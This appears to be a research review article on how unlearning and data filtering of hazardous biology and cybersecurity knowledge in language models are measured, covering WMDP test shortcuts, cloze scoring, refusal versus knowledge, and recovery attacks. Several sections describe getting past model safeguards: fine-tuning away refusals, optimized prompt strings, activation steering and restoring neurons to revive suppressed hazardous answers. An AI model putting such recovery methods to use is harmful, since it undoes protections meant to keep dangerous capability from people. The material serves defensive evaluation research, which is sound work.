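| Strong filter throughout | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Strong filter, then weak | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43 | 89.14 | 64.63 |

O'Brien and colleagues say the gap between the last two columns confirms that the original test contains many exploitable patterns. But the strong filter lowered the score by 24.2 points on the shortcut questions and by only 8.5 on the others. If the shortcuts required no biology, the filtered model should have kept most of its score on the shortcut questions.

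This is probably because some of these questions do require knowledge of biology. When only one of the four options is a true statement, a model that knows the subject can pick it without reading the question. The label "shortcut" therefore covers both these questions and ones where cues such as length give away the answer. Removing all of them makes it harder to score well without knowing biology, but also discards some questions that measure knowledge well.

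Some shortcuts probably remain in the robust set, because a question stayed in if any of the three models got it wrong. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's correct answers gives options-only scores of 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the other 868. The filtered models scored about 34% to 35% with the questions visible, barely more than Llama 3.3 scored without them. Llama 3.3 is much larger and knows more biology, so the filtered models might not reach its score from the options alone. Still, a score of 34% on the robust set may reflect very little hazardous knowledge.

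### Scoring each answer separately

The second remedy was a cloze test, which never shows the model the options. O'Brien and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model identify questions that make sense only with the options visible, such as those with "All of the above" as an answer. Removing these 197 questions left 1,076. For each of the others, the software ran the model four times, once per answer, and calculated how probable the model found that answer after the question:

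$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of answer $a$, and $|a|$ is the answer's length. The answer with the highest $s$ counts as the model's choice. Without dividing by length, the test would favor short answers, because every extra token lowers the total probability.

A cloze test rules out many shortcuts because the model never sees the answer options and so can't compare them. But a correct answer in unusual wording may score lower than a wrong answer in familiar wording, even when the model knows the fact. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.28% on the cloze test, compared with 72.43% on the full multiple-choice set.

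EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that led the study, lists exact scores for 15 of the study's 18 models on the model page for its baseline, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The last two columns show the chance-corrected reduction.

| Model | 868 multiple-choice questions (%) | 1,076 cloze questions (%) | Reduction, multiple choice | Reduction, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.97 | 36.34 | – | – |
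| Strong filter throughout | 35.37 | 24.44 | 42% | 105% |
| Strong filter, then weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 50% | 84% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 | 75% | 64% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42 | 24.44 | 87% | 105% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.00 | 26.12 | 100% | 90% |

The adversarial training in the fifth row disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers, then trains the model not to give them.

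On multiple choice, both versions of circuit breaking beat both filters. On the cloze test, the strong filter beats plain circuit breaking by 4.7 points but ties with the adversarial version. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as slightly better overall on cloze questions, but the two filters average 25.6% and the two versions of circuit breaking average 26.8%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

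The strong filter may not have removed everything, despite the reduction of 105%. The baseline was only 11.3 points above chance on the cloze test, so sampling error alone would allow a true reduction of about 80%. The two columns also cover different questions. Many of the 405 shortcut questions presumably remain in the cloze set, so a difference between the columns may come from the questions as well as the format. O'Brien and colleagues have published both sets, so others could compare the formats on the questions that appear in both.

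### Why the format favors different methods

A filtered model processes hazardous text normally but was trained on little of it. On a multiple-choice question, it can still use general biology to rule out an option, or use cues in the wording. A cloze question gives it no options to compare, so missing knowledge lowers its score more directly.

Circuit breaking leaves the model's training intact but scrambles its activations when it processes hazardous text. A multiple-choice prompt contains a question and four technical answers, all of which may trigger the scrambling. The model then has trouble using the options, whether through knowledge or shortcuts. A cloze prompt contains less hazardous text, which may be why plain circuit breaking leaves a little more of the capability in that format.

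This explanation also fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, while circuit-broken models did not. However, their experiments don't isolate the cause. A direct test would run circuit-broken models on the same questions with one, two and four options visible and measure whether accuracy falls toward chance as hazardous text is added.

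Attempts to draw out the capability also gave different results in the two formats. O'Brien and colleagues used a small set of separate questions to search for changes to the models' activations that led to correct answers. These changes were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but did not raise their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general strategies for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, the higher score is weak evidence that the models know the hazardous facts.

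Two other methods changed only the prompt. One added 16 solved questions, and the other added a string of characters that software had optimized to produce correct answers. Filtering held up better on average than circuit breaking against the optimized string, but worse against the solved questions. The solved questions may have helped filtered models learn how WMDP questions are written, while giving circuit-broken models more hazardous text to scramble. Models that combined filtering and circuit breaking resisted the solved questions.

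### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen filtering by teaching the model false information about the removed subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that the text still looked plausible to a non-expert. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training for strongly filtered models.

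The false documents often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them. Their only apparent benefit was that models learned slightly more slowly when later trained on real hazardous papers, and this showed up only on multiple-choice questions.

False statements shouldn't teach a model correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the text instead made the models more attuned to biology in general, which helped them use shortcuts in the test. They also suspect that the false claims didn't form a coherent set of beliefs because Claude rewrote each paper too independently.

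If the claim about shortcuts is right, a score can rise without any gain in hazardous knowledge, and filtering might lower a score partly by making the model less familiar with biological language. But the rewritten papers still contained some true biology. The instructions for the plausible version required Claude to keep common-knowledge biology unchanged, and some advanced facts could have survived by mistake. Training another filtered model on true text about harmless biology would help separate these explanations. If its score rose as much, general familiarity with biological language would be enough to explain the increase.

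### Asking about the same fact in another way

Even without shortcuts, a low score may apply only to the questions used for unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this with claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions: two multiple-choice, two true/false, two fill-in-the-blank and two that asked whether a given reason explains a statement. The researchers divided the questions into two sets covering the same claims, trained the model to unlearn one set and tested it on both.

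The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the computer science claims before and after unlearning with gradient difference (GradDiff), which Rinberg and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Set used for unlearning | Score on that set | Score on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | First | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Second | 89.2 → 83.6 | 94.2 → 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | First | 93.7 → 74.1 | 77.6 → 80.0 |
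| Llama 3 8B | Second | 77.6 → 37.9 | 93.7 → 88.8 |

In three of the four cases, the model's score fell much more on the questions used for unlearning than on new questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface patterns rather than the claim itself. OLMo's results after unlearning the second set don't fit that conclusion, because its score fell more on the other set.

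Negative preference optimization, the less damaging alternative to gradient ascent, was another exception. On the retracted papers, unlearning the second set lowered Llama's score on it from 76.2% to 1.8%, and its score on the first set from 84.6% to 44.4%. Forgetting did spread to new questions here, but MMLU also fell by about eight points. The 1.8% score is also suspiciously low, because guessing would score far higher if the set still had a normal share of true/false questions. The model may have stopped answering in the expected form, which an exact-match test counts as forgetting.

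Paul and colleagues also found more forgetting on simpler formats, such as true/false, and when they used more paraphrased questions about each claim. The measured suppression can therefore vary with question type even when the claim stays the same. Chance accuracy is also 50% on a true/false question, 25% with four options and close to zero on a fill-in-the-blank question. A study that mixes formats should report each one separately and correct each for chance.

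### Changing the reference answer

Some unlearning tests score the probability a model assigns to a particular wording of the correct answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how sensitive this kind of score can be. The paper uses TOFU, a test with questions about invented authors, so researchers can easily train a reference model that has never seen the facts.

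TOFU measures unlearning in three steps:

1. For each question, it divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, after adjusting for length. A model that knows the fact should have a low ratio.
2. It compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model, using a statistical test of whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution.
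3. It reports the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value as "forget quality". A score near 0 means that the test found little difference between the models, and a very negative score means that they clearly differ.

Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of the authors from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 when measured with paraphrased answers, but the unlearned model scored only −31.05 when they substituted the original answers, which the unlearning method had trained on. In the examples they print, the model still repeats the original answers word for word.

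A p-value also depends on the number of questions, so these scores can't show how much knowledge remains. The examples matter more because they show the model could look partly unlearned on the standard test while still giving the information to anyone who asked.

Cho and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of answers instead. Their measure, FADE, samples 100 answers per question from both the unlearned model and a reference model, then computes the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many methods with near-perfect conventional scores moved the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning. But FADE requires a reference model that never saw the removed data, which for hazardous biology means training a model from scratch on well-filtered data.

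The cloze version of WMDP has a similar weakness because it tests one wording of each correct answer. An unlearning method could make that wording improbable while leaving the model able to state the fact another way. This is less of a concern with filtering, which doesn't train the model to avoid specific answers. A useful check would be to word every answer, correct and incorrect, in several ways and see whether the measured suppression stays about the same.

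### When the intervention and the test share a source

A filter designed with the test's own materials may work better on that test than on other hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of blocked terms from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers, which includes papers that experts used to write the test questions. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labeled biology papers. They also took training examples for the classifier from the same collection.

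The filter is therefore likely to remove text on the topics that WMDP covers. It may miss hazardous topics that the collection leaves out, and WMDP has few questions that would reveal these gaps. The drop on WMDP could then be larger than the drop in hazardous knowledge generally.

In Anthropic's filtering study, Chen and colleagues compared classifiers partly on Claude's answers to WMDP questions, then chose the final filter partly by how much each candidate lowered WMDP scores. Choosing the filter this way can exaggerate the reported drop, as can picking one threshold from several.

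Some unlearning studies have even more overlap. *EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) both unlearn from WMDP's biology questions themselves and then measure forgetting by the drop in accuracy on WMDP biology. A method could do well on this measure just by teaching the model to avoid certain answers to these prompts.

A "holdout" set doesn't always solve this problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) selects 144 high-quality WMDP biology questions and reports results on a holdout of 112. It follows a procedure from Deeb and Roger that unlearns all the data, retrains the model on 80% and tests it on the remaining 20%. This split shows whether retraining on some facts brings back others, but the test facts were also in the unlearning data. With only 112 questions, a score near chance has a margin of error of about eight percentage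 points.

Using WMDP's papers to build a filter is defensible. A developer has to define hazardous knowledge somehow, and these papers reflect expert judgment. A test of whether the filter removed what its designers meant to remove should cover the same subject.

The filter was also much broader than the test. Its terms include general laboratory vocabulary, and it removed a lot of harmless biology. It caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a held-out set, which included papers that Llama hadn't taken terms from. The terms therefore worked beyond the papers they came from, although the held-out papers belonged to the same collection.

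The best defense of Anthropic's study is that the Sonnet classifier had no obvious advantage in lowering WMDP scores when used as a second step, even though it had done best on the texts made from WMDP questions. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that the content matched the information they wanted to remove. But neither point addresses the fact that they chose the final filter by its WMDP results.

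Overlap with the test seems more worrying for unlearning. Rinberg and colleagues found a gap between WMDP questions and questions on related topics, as one would expect if the unlearning methods had partly fitted the test.

An independent test would help show how much overlap matters. Other experts would write questions on the same kinds of hazard from different sources, without seeing the blocked terms or the WMDP questions. The baseline would need to score about as well on the new questions as on WMDP, or a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of overlap. If the filtered model's score dropped by a similar amount on both tests, the filter would probably have removed the subject broadly. A much smaller drop on the new questions would suggest that WMDP had overstated the effect.

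A check that takes less work could use the existing models. O'Brien and colleagues set aside nearly 4,900 hazardous papers to tune and test their filters, so those papers didn't supply any blocked terms. Comparing the models' scores on questions based on those papers with their scores on questions based on the other 15,231 would show whether the filter works better on the papers that supplied its terms. Li and colleagues haven't published which paper each question came from, so for now only they could make this comparison. Finding no difference wouldn't show whether the filter works on hazardous topics missing from the entire collection.

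## Refusing, hiding and not knowing

A model can do worse than its baseline on a well-designed test for three reasons. It may decline to answer, it may hold the knowledge but fail to express it, or it may lack the knowledge. Only in the third case has the intervention removed anything. Evaluators can often tell the causes apart by measuring the same model in several ways:

| Measurement | Model refuses | Knowledge is blocked | Knowledge is absent |
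|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Low | Low | Low |
| Most probable letter, A to D | Unchanged | Low | Low |
| Most probable answer text | Unchanged | Often high | Low |
| Score after retraining on other facts from the same field | Unchanged | Rises | Stays low |

Real models won't always fit one column. The same model may refuse some questions, not know the answers to others, and have trouble using what it knows on the rest.

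### Measuring willingness and knowledge separately

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate how dangerous an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, becomes once someone removes its safeguards. They used one set of questions to measure the model's willingness to help and another to measure its knowledge.

For willingness, they used 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, which another AI model had written. An automated grader judged whether each response complied or refused. For knowledge, they used the WMDP biology questions and counted the most probable letter as the model's answer, even when its most likely response was a refusal. Multiplying the two results gives what they call effective dangerous capability:

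$$E = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{without safeguards}} - E_{\text{with safeguards}}$$

Across five Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Meta's safety training had therefore changed which requests the models answered but had little effect on their knowledge.

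Using 5% and 95% as round figures for both the smallest and the largest model gives:

| Model | Accuracy | $E$ with safeguards | $E$ without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap grows with size because larger models contain more knowledge. With safeguards, $E$ stayed below 0.05 for most models regardless of size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often than the others. Someone who tested only the released versions could easily have concluded that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest.

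The product overstates the danger of weak models, because a model that complies with every request and guesses on every WMDP question would still get 0.25. Correcting accuracy for guessing gives 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. Their values of $E$ without safeguards become 0.38 and 0.76, which makes the largest model twice as dangerous as the smallest instead of about one and a half times. Even 40% may be too high for the smallest model, because its uncorrected 55% is only nine points above what it could get by always picking the longest option.

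Multiplying also assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions it agrees to answer as it is on WMDP. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if models do worse on dangerous questions, the product will overestimate their capability. They found a related problem on 100 harmless trivia questions, where models that had lost their safeguards through further training typically gave answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, although their multiple-choice accuracy had hardly changed. A second method of removing safeguards left answer quality about the same.

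### What a refusal test can show

Some tests measure only whether a model is willing to answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates in fields such as virology and microbiology. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, and 149 concern research that could do harm but that vetted scientists may need to discuss. The model should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including commonly known facts about risky subjects.

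The harmless prompts make the test useful for developers, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every prompt that mentions a virus. But BioTIER can't show whether a model has lost knowledge. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that refusal tests measure whether a model responds, not what it knows or can produce.

A model that knows a great deal about dangerous viruses could refuse all 398 prompts, while a model that lost this knowledge through data filtering could answer every prompt incorrectly. The first would have a refusal rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, but anyone who got past the refusals would learn far more from the first. For the same reason, comparing a model's refusal rate before and after unlearning would be almost useless for judging whether the unlearning worked.

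Companies make a similar distinction when they assess their own models. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in capabilities relevant to biological risk. A high refusal rate for Opus 4.8 would therefore be evidence about its safeguards, not evidence that it knows less.

### When refusals count as errors

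Mixing the two measurements can make refusal training look like unlearning. Take a test of 1,000 four-option questions. The baseline knows 600 of the answers and guesses on the other 400, getting 100 of those right, so it scores 70%. The modified model has exactly the same knowledge, but after extra refusal training it declines 500 of the questions. Its score depends on which ones it declines and on how the evaluator treats refusals:

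| Questions the modified model declines | Score if refusals count as errors | Score if refusals are left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 500 at random | 35% | 70% |
| 500 that it knows | 20% | 40% |
| All 400 that it doesn't know, and 100 that it does | 50% | 100% |

When the model's random refusals count as errors, its score halves. The chance-corrected reduction is 78%, not far from the 84% that RMU achieved on Zephyr's biology score, even though this model has lost no knowledge.

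Leaving out the refused questions solves the problem only if refusals are unrelated to whether the model could answer correctly. Refusal training might teach a model to refuse the questions it recognizes as hazardous, and those may well be the ones it can answer best. In the extreme case in the third row, the model scores 40% on the remaining questions, which still looks like a 67% reduction. If the model instead refuses mainly the questions it can't answer, it seems to have become better at the subject.

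A model that knows nothing but always picks an option should still get about a quarter of the questions right, so a score well below 25% is a warning sign. But in this example, a model that refused at random would have to decline more than 64% of the questions to score below 25%.

Taking the most probable answer letter, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, gives 70% in every row, provided that refusal training hasn't changed the letter probabilities. An evaluator who sees only written answers can compare helpful-only versions of both models instead. In either case, it helps to report each model's refusal rate, its accuracy on the questions it answered, and its accuracy on all questions when it has to choose.

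Refusal doesn't seem to explain most low scores after unlearning. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a search for a clear internal refusal signal in models produced by six methods for unlearning hazardous biology. Only one model had such a signal, and blocking it cut that model's refusal rate from 98% to zero. The other models may have refused in some way the search could not detect, but something else more likely stopped them from answering correctly.

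### Knowledge that survives a low score

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of open models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program but did not study Anthropic's own models. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

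Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) reports on a study of 23 unlearned models and the 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions. On the standard test, where a model chooses a letter from A to D, accuracy fell toward chance while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

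The second measurement works much like a cloze test. For example, a model asked which planet is closest to the Sun might pick the wrong letter from four options but still assign a much higher probability to "Mercury" than to "Venus" as the continuation of the question. To choose the right letter, the model has to work out the answer, find it among the options and produce the matching letter. Unlearning can lower the multiple-choice score by disrupting any of these steps.

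A result above 50% is hard to explain unless some knowledge survived. With four answers, luck alone would put the correct one first about 25% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored 24.44% on cloze questions about biology, so wording seems to give little help in that format. The comparison is imperfect because the subject was different and Shone and Dunlap looked only at questions the original model got right. If the original got some of them right because the wording was familiar, an unlearned copy could still rank the same answers first without having the knowledge.

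The figure of 14 out of 23 also counts models rather than measuring how much knowledge remained. A model that ranked the correct answer first on 51% of the questions counts the same as one that did so on 95%. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge or still have it in a form this test doesn't detect.

### Two ways of blocking an answer

Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms. In one, the methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input sets off. After unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity, and their output acted as noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. These neurons still responded weakly to other text, so harmless text produced little noise and the model worked normally on it, which is why the control tests looked good.

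RMU works in a similar way, by distorting a model's activations on hazardous text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) reports that removing this distortion brought back a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may have destroyed some of that knowledge, or the distortion may not have been fully removed.

The second mechanism acts near the output. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, its simpler variant SimNPO, and TAR seem to leave the middle layers able to compute the answer, which later layers then suppress. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that these methods increased the activity of a group of neurons that respond to every kind of text. The increase was 3 to 50 times for most of the methods and several hundred times for TAR. It also affects harmless text, which may help explain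 why Rinberg and colleagues found that TAR lowered accuracy even on topics far from the target.

To test whether the changed neurons were responsible, Shone and Dunlap restored some of them to their state before unlearning. A single model had about 460,000 neurons. In a few models, restoring several dozen put some of the suppressed answers back in first place, while restoring neurons chosen at random had almost no effect. A few dozen neurons could hardly store a whole field of cybersecurity, so the knowledge must have remained elsewhere in the network.

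Unlearning with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the models' activations for cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When the researchers canceled that shift, the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

These experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about what an attacker could do. Restoring neurons to their earlier state requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has that copy doesn't need to repair the unlearned one. The researchers also didn't test whether any of the models could help with a real cyberattack. Inc. Russia adds that the study doesn't prove complete removal impossible, because it examined only particular models and methods.

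The standard test may favor methods that hide knowledge. The keyword search in *SHRED* suggested that the unlearning text covers fewer than half of the WMDP cybersecurity questions. To bring the score down to 25%, a method therefore has to interfere with cybersecurity as a whole, and a trigger that responds to the subject does this very well. Shone and Dunlap similarly suggest that a method that truly erased the information might do badly on current tests. They propose separating hazardous knowledge from the rest during the original training, as Roland and colleagues do with removable modules.

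### Evidence from prompts

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found less evidence of hidden knowledge. They tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models, using written answers, output probabilities and the models' internal activations. Accuracy in the written answers closely matched that in the output probabilities, so they think it unlikely that the models hide knowledge through changes in answer format. RMU and TAR held up well when the researchers altered the prompts, but ELM did not.

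This doesn't necessarily contradict Shone and Dunlap. If noise disrupts the calculation before the model reaches its output, it will worsen both the written answer and the probabilities behind it, so the two will agree closely however much knowledge remains. TAR's strong result shows that altered prompts couldn't get past its block. Knowledge may still remain behind that block, since TAR is one of the methods in which Shone and Dunlap saw signs of the answer forming in the middle layers.

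In a more recent controlled experiment by Microsoft Research, different questions and strategic prompts alone could recover specific information that standard tests could suggest a model had forgotten (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, 2026). The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), but the typical rate may be much lower. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often a model that had never learned the facts would have given the same answers.

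Whether hidden knowledge matters depends partly on who has access to the model. When a company runs a model on its own computers, users can send prompts but can't change the weights, so a block that resists prompts may provide real protection. For an open-weight model, an evaluator has to assume that someone will try to change the weights, so the same block offers much less protection.

### The recovered share of the gap

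Evaluators can measure how fragile an intervention is by trying to bring the capability back. Let $B$ be the baseline's score, $M$ the modified model's score and $M'$ its score after the attempt. The recovered share of the gap is

$$r = \frac{M' - M}{B - M}$$

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score from 73.2% to 28.0%, and an attempt at recovery raises it to 53.9%. The attempt regains 25.9 of the 45.2 points lost, so $r$ is 57%. This ratio needs no correction for guessing, because subtracting the chance level from all three scores leaves it unchanged.

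With 1,273 WMDP biology questions, sampling error alone would give this result a 95% interval of about 50% to 64%, if the three scores vary independently. The estimate becomes useless when the original gap is small. The gap in Anthropic's filtering study was 2.9 points, so a chance gain of one point would look like a 34% recovery.

Some studies instead report recovery as a percentage of the baseline's accuracy, which gives higher numbers. In the example above, the recovered model has 74% of the baseline's accuracy, but it already had 38% before the recovery attempt. The 88% in Deeb and Roger's 2024 study is a figure of this kind. With a baseline of 70% and an unlearned score of 30%, recovering 88% of the baseline's accuracy would mean a return to 61.6%, which is 79% of the gap between the two scores.

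By 2024, other researchers had also extracted knowledge at similar rates from original and unlearned models by examining their internal activations. Results since then have been little better. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes the results of adversarial evaluations as consistently negative.

A recovered share means little without the effort behind it, since enough training can teach almost any model almost any subject. The effort in three of the studies was very different:

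| Study | Intervention | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Refusal training | Methods that included further training on 51 examples | Compliance rose from under 5% in most models to as much as 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Unlearning | Restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons | Some suppressed answers ranked first again in some models |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Data filtering | Up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens | Filtered models showed substantial resistance |

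### Why filtered models hold out longer

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on up to about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more hazardous text than most recovery experiments use. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training safeguards, which developers add to a finished model. The filtering caused no visible loss in unrelated capabilities.

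O'Brien and colleagues explain the weakness of post-training methods by quoting Jain and others (2023), who argue that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's existing capabilities without altering them. A little more training can remove the wrapper, and the capability reappears. A filtered model has much less of the capability to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

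This is the best evidence so far that filtering removes more knowledge than the alternatives, even though circuit breaking produced lower scores on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion each model originally trained on. A determined group with the right documents would need far less computing power to teach the model the subject than to train a new one. Its difficulty would be obtaining the documents and knowing which ones mattered.

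The result also can't establish whether untried attacks would work. A successful recovery proves that the capability can be recovered with a certain amount of effort, but a failed one may only mean that the evaluator chose a poor method. Dombrowski and colleagues built automatic tuning into their toolkit because earlier work had shown that small differences in training settings can decide whether a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard survives.

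### Giving both models the same effort

Any method that draws out a hidden capability can also improve an ordinary model, by teaching it the format of the test or refreshing what it knows about the subject. If the evaluator applies the method only to the modified model, all of that improvement looks like recovered capability.

Suppose the same further training that took the modified model from 28.0% to 53.9% would also take the baseline from 73.2% to 77.2%. The remaining gap is then 23.3 points, not 19.3. The share of the original gap that has disappeared is

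$$1 - \frac{B' - M'}{B - M} = 1 - \frac{77.2 - 53.9}{73.2 - 28.0} = 48\%$$

where $B'$ is the baseline's score after the same training. That is nine points lower than the first estimate. Neither figure is wrong, but 57% describes how close an attacker could get to the original baseline, and 48% describes how much of the intervention's effect has gone. The second can still be too high if the baseline is near the ceiling, where even a large gain in ability adds few points.

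Putting too little effort into eliciting the modified model's capabilities causes the opposite error. Developers have often spent months finding the prompts and settings that get the best performance from the baseline. If they reuse these for a modified model whose activations on hazardous text have changed, they may measure a large suppression that would be smaller with better prompts.

Equal effort means giving each model the same amount of data and computing power and the same number of attempts. The settings can differ, because a learning rate that suits the baseline may ruin a model that has undergone unlearning. It is fairer to use the settings that work best for each model.

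The number of attempts matters because evaluators normally report the best one. If every attempt has the same true score and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 independent attempts will be about 2.8 points too high on average. Trying 20 methods on the modified model and one on the baseline therefore exaggerates the recovery. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best attempt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

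Both models should also retake the control tests after further training. Such training made the Llama models worse at answering trivia questions, so it could lower a hazardous-capability score through general damage and make the suppression seem stronger than it is.

### Relearning or hidden knowledge

A model's score can rise after further training because the training uncovered old knowledge or because it taught new knowledge. If the training text contains the test answers, even a model that never knew them may improve. A 57% recovery could then occur even if the removal was complete.

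Deeb and Roger's test distinguishes between these explanations. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which nobody could guess from the facts used in retraining.

Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out anyone else's. So if retraining a model on some birthdays brings back others that the retraining text never mentioned, those others must still have been in the weights.

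In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the text used for unlearning contained every fact but not in the test's multiple-choice format, so a method could not succeed just by teaching the model to avoid certain letters or options. The three kinds of method in the study were gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers.

Facts about biology are more closely related to each other than people's birthdays are. A model that relearns how one virus enters a cell may be able to work out something about related viruses, and retraining on any biology can make a model better at recognizing plausible answers. Some of the improvement on the held-out facts may therefore be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

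A reference model that never had the knowledge can show how much. The evaluator gives it the same retraining as the unlearned model and subtracts its improvement:

$$\text{hidden knowledge} \approx (M' - M) - (F' - F)$$

Here $F$ and $F'$ are the reference model's scores before and after retraining. If retraining raises the unlearned model's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and the reference model's from 30% to 36%, about 20 points of the unlearned model's 25.9-point gain came from knowledge it still had. The estimate is too low if unlearning damaged the model's general ability to learn, and less reliable if the two models started from very different scores.

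TOFU is about invented authors, so such a reference is easy to train, and *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* uses one. The study measures recovery by the average probability of the correct answer, which can show that knowledge has partly returned before the model starts to give that answer.

For hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues' models are close to what the control requires. Their circuit-broken model was trained on the hazardous documents before the intervention, while their filtered models were trained on few of them. An evaluator could retrain the circuit-broken model and a filtered model on half of a set of hazardous facts, then test both on the other half. If the circuit-broken model's score rose much more, that would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, particularly if both models improved equally on the facts used for retraining.

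How quickly a model learns the removed material can also reveal hidden knowledge when its scores do not. In one experiment, researchers took a model that had learned both the material to keep and the material to remove, and trained it to copy the outputs of a reference model that had learned only the material to keep. The two models then behaved almost identically, but when the researchers taught both the removed material, the first model learned it much faster. It also learned faster than a third model, which had been trained from random weights to copy the same reference.

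## Comparisons in protein and genome models

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is bad at predicting the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants). This is probably because its developers left those genomes out of the training data. No version of Evo 2 was trained with them included, so there is no baseline, and nobody knows how well the model would have done without the exclusion.

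### What the models do

Evo 2 works like a language model for DNA, predicting each letter (A, C, G or T) from the letters before it. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the larger of Evo 2's two versions on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other life. Biologists can use it to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to generate new DNA. ESM-2 is a protein language model that fills in hidden amino acids, and ESM3-open can also design a protein to fit a partial description of its structure or function.

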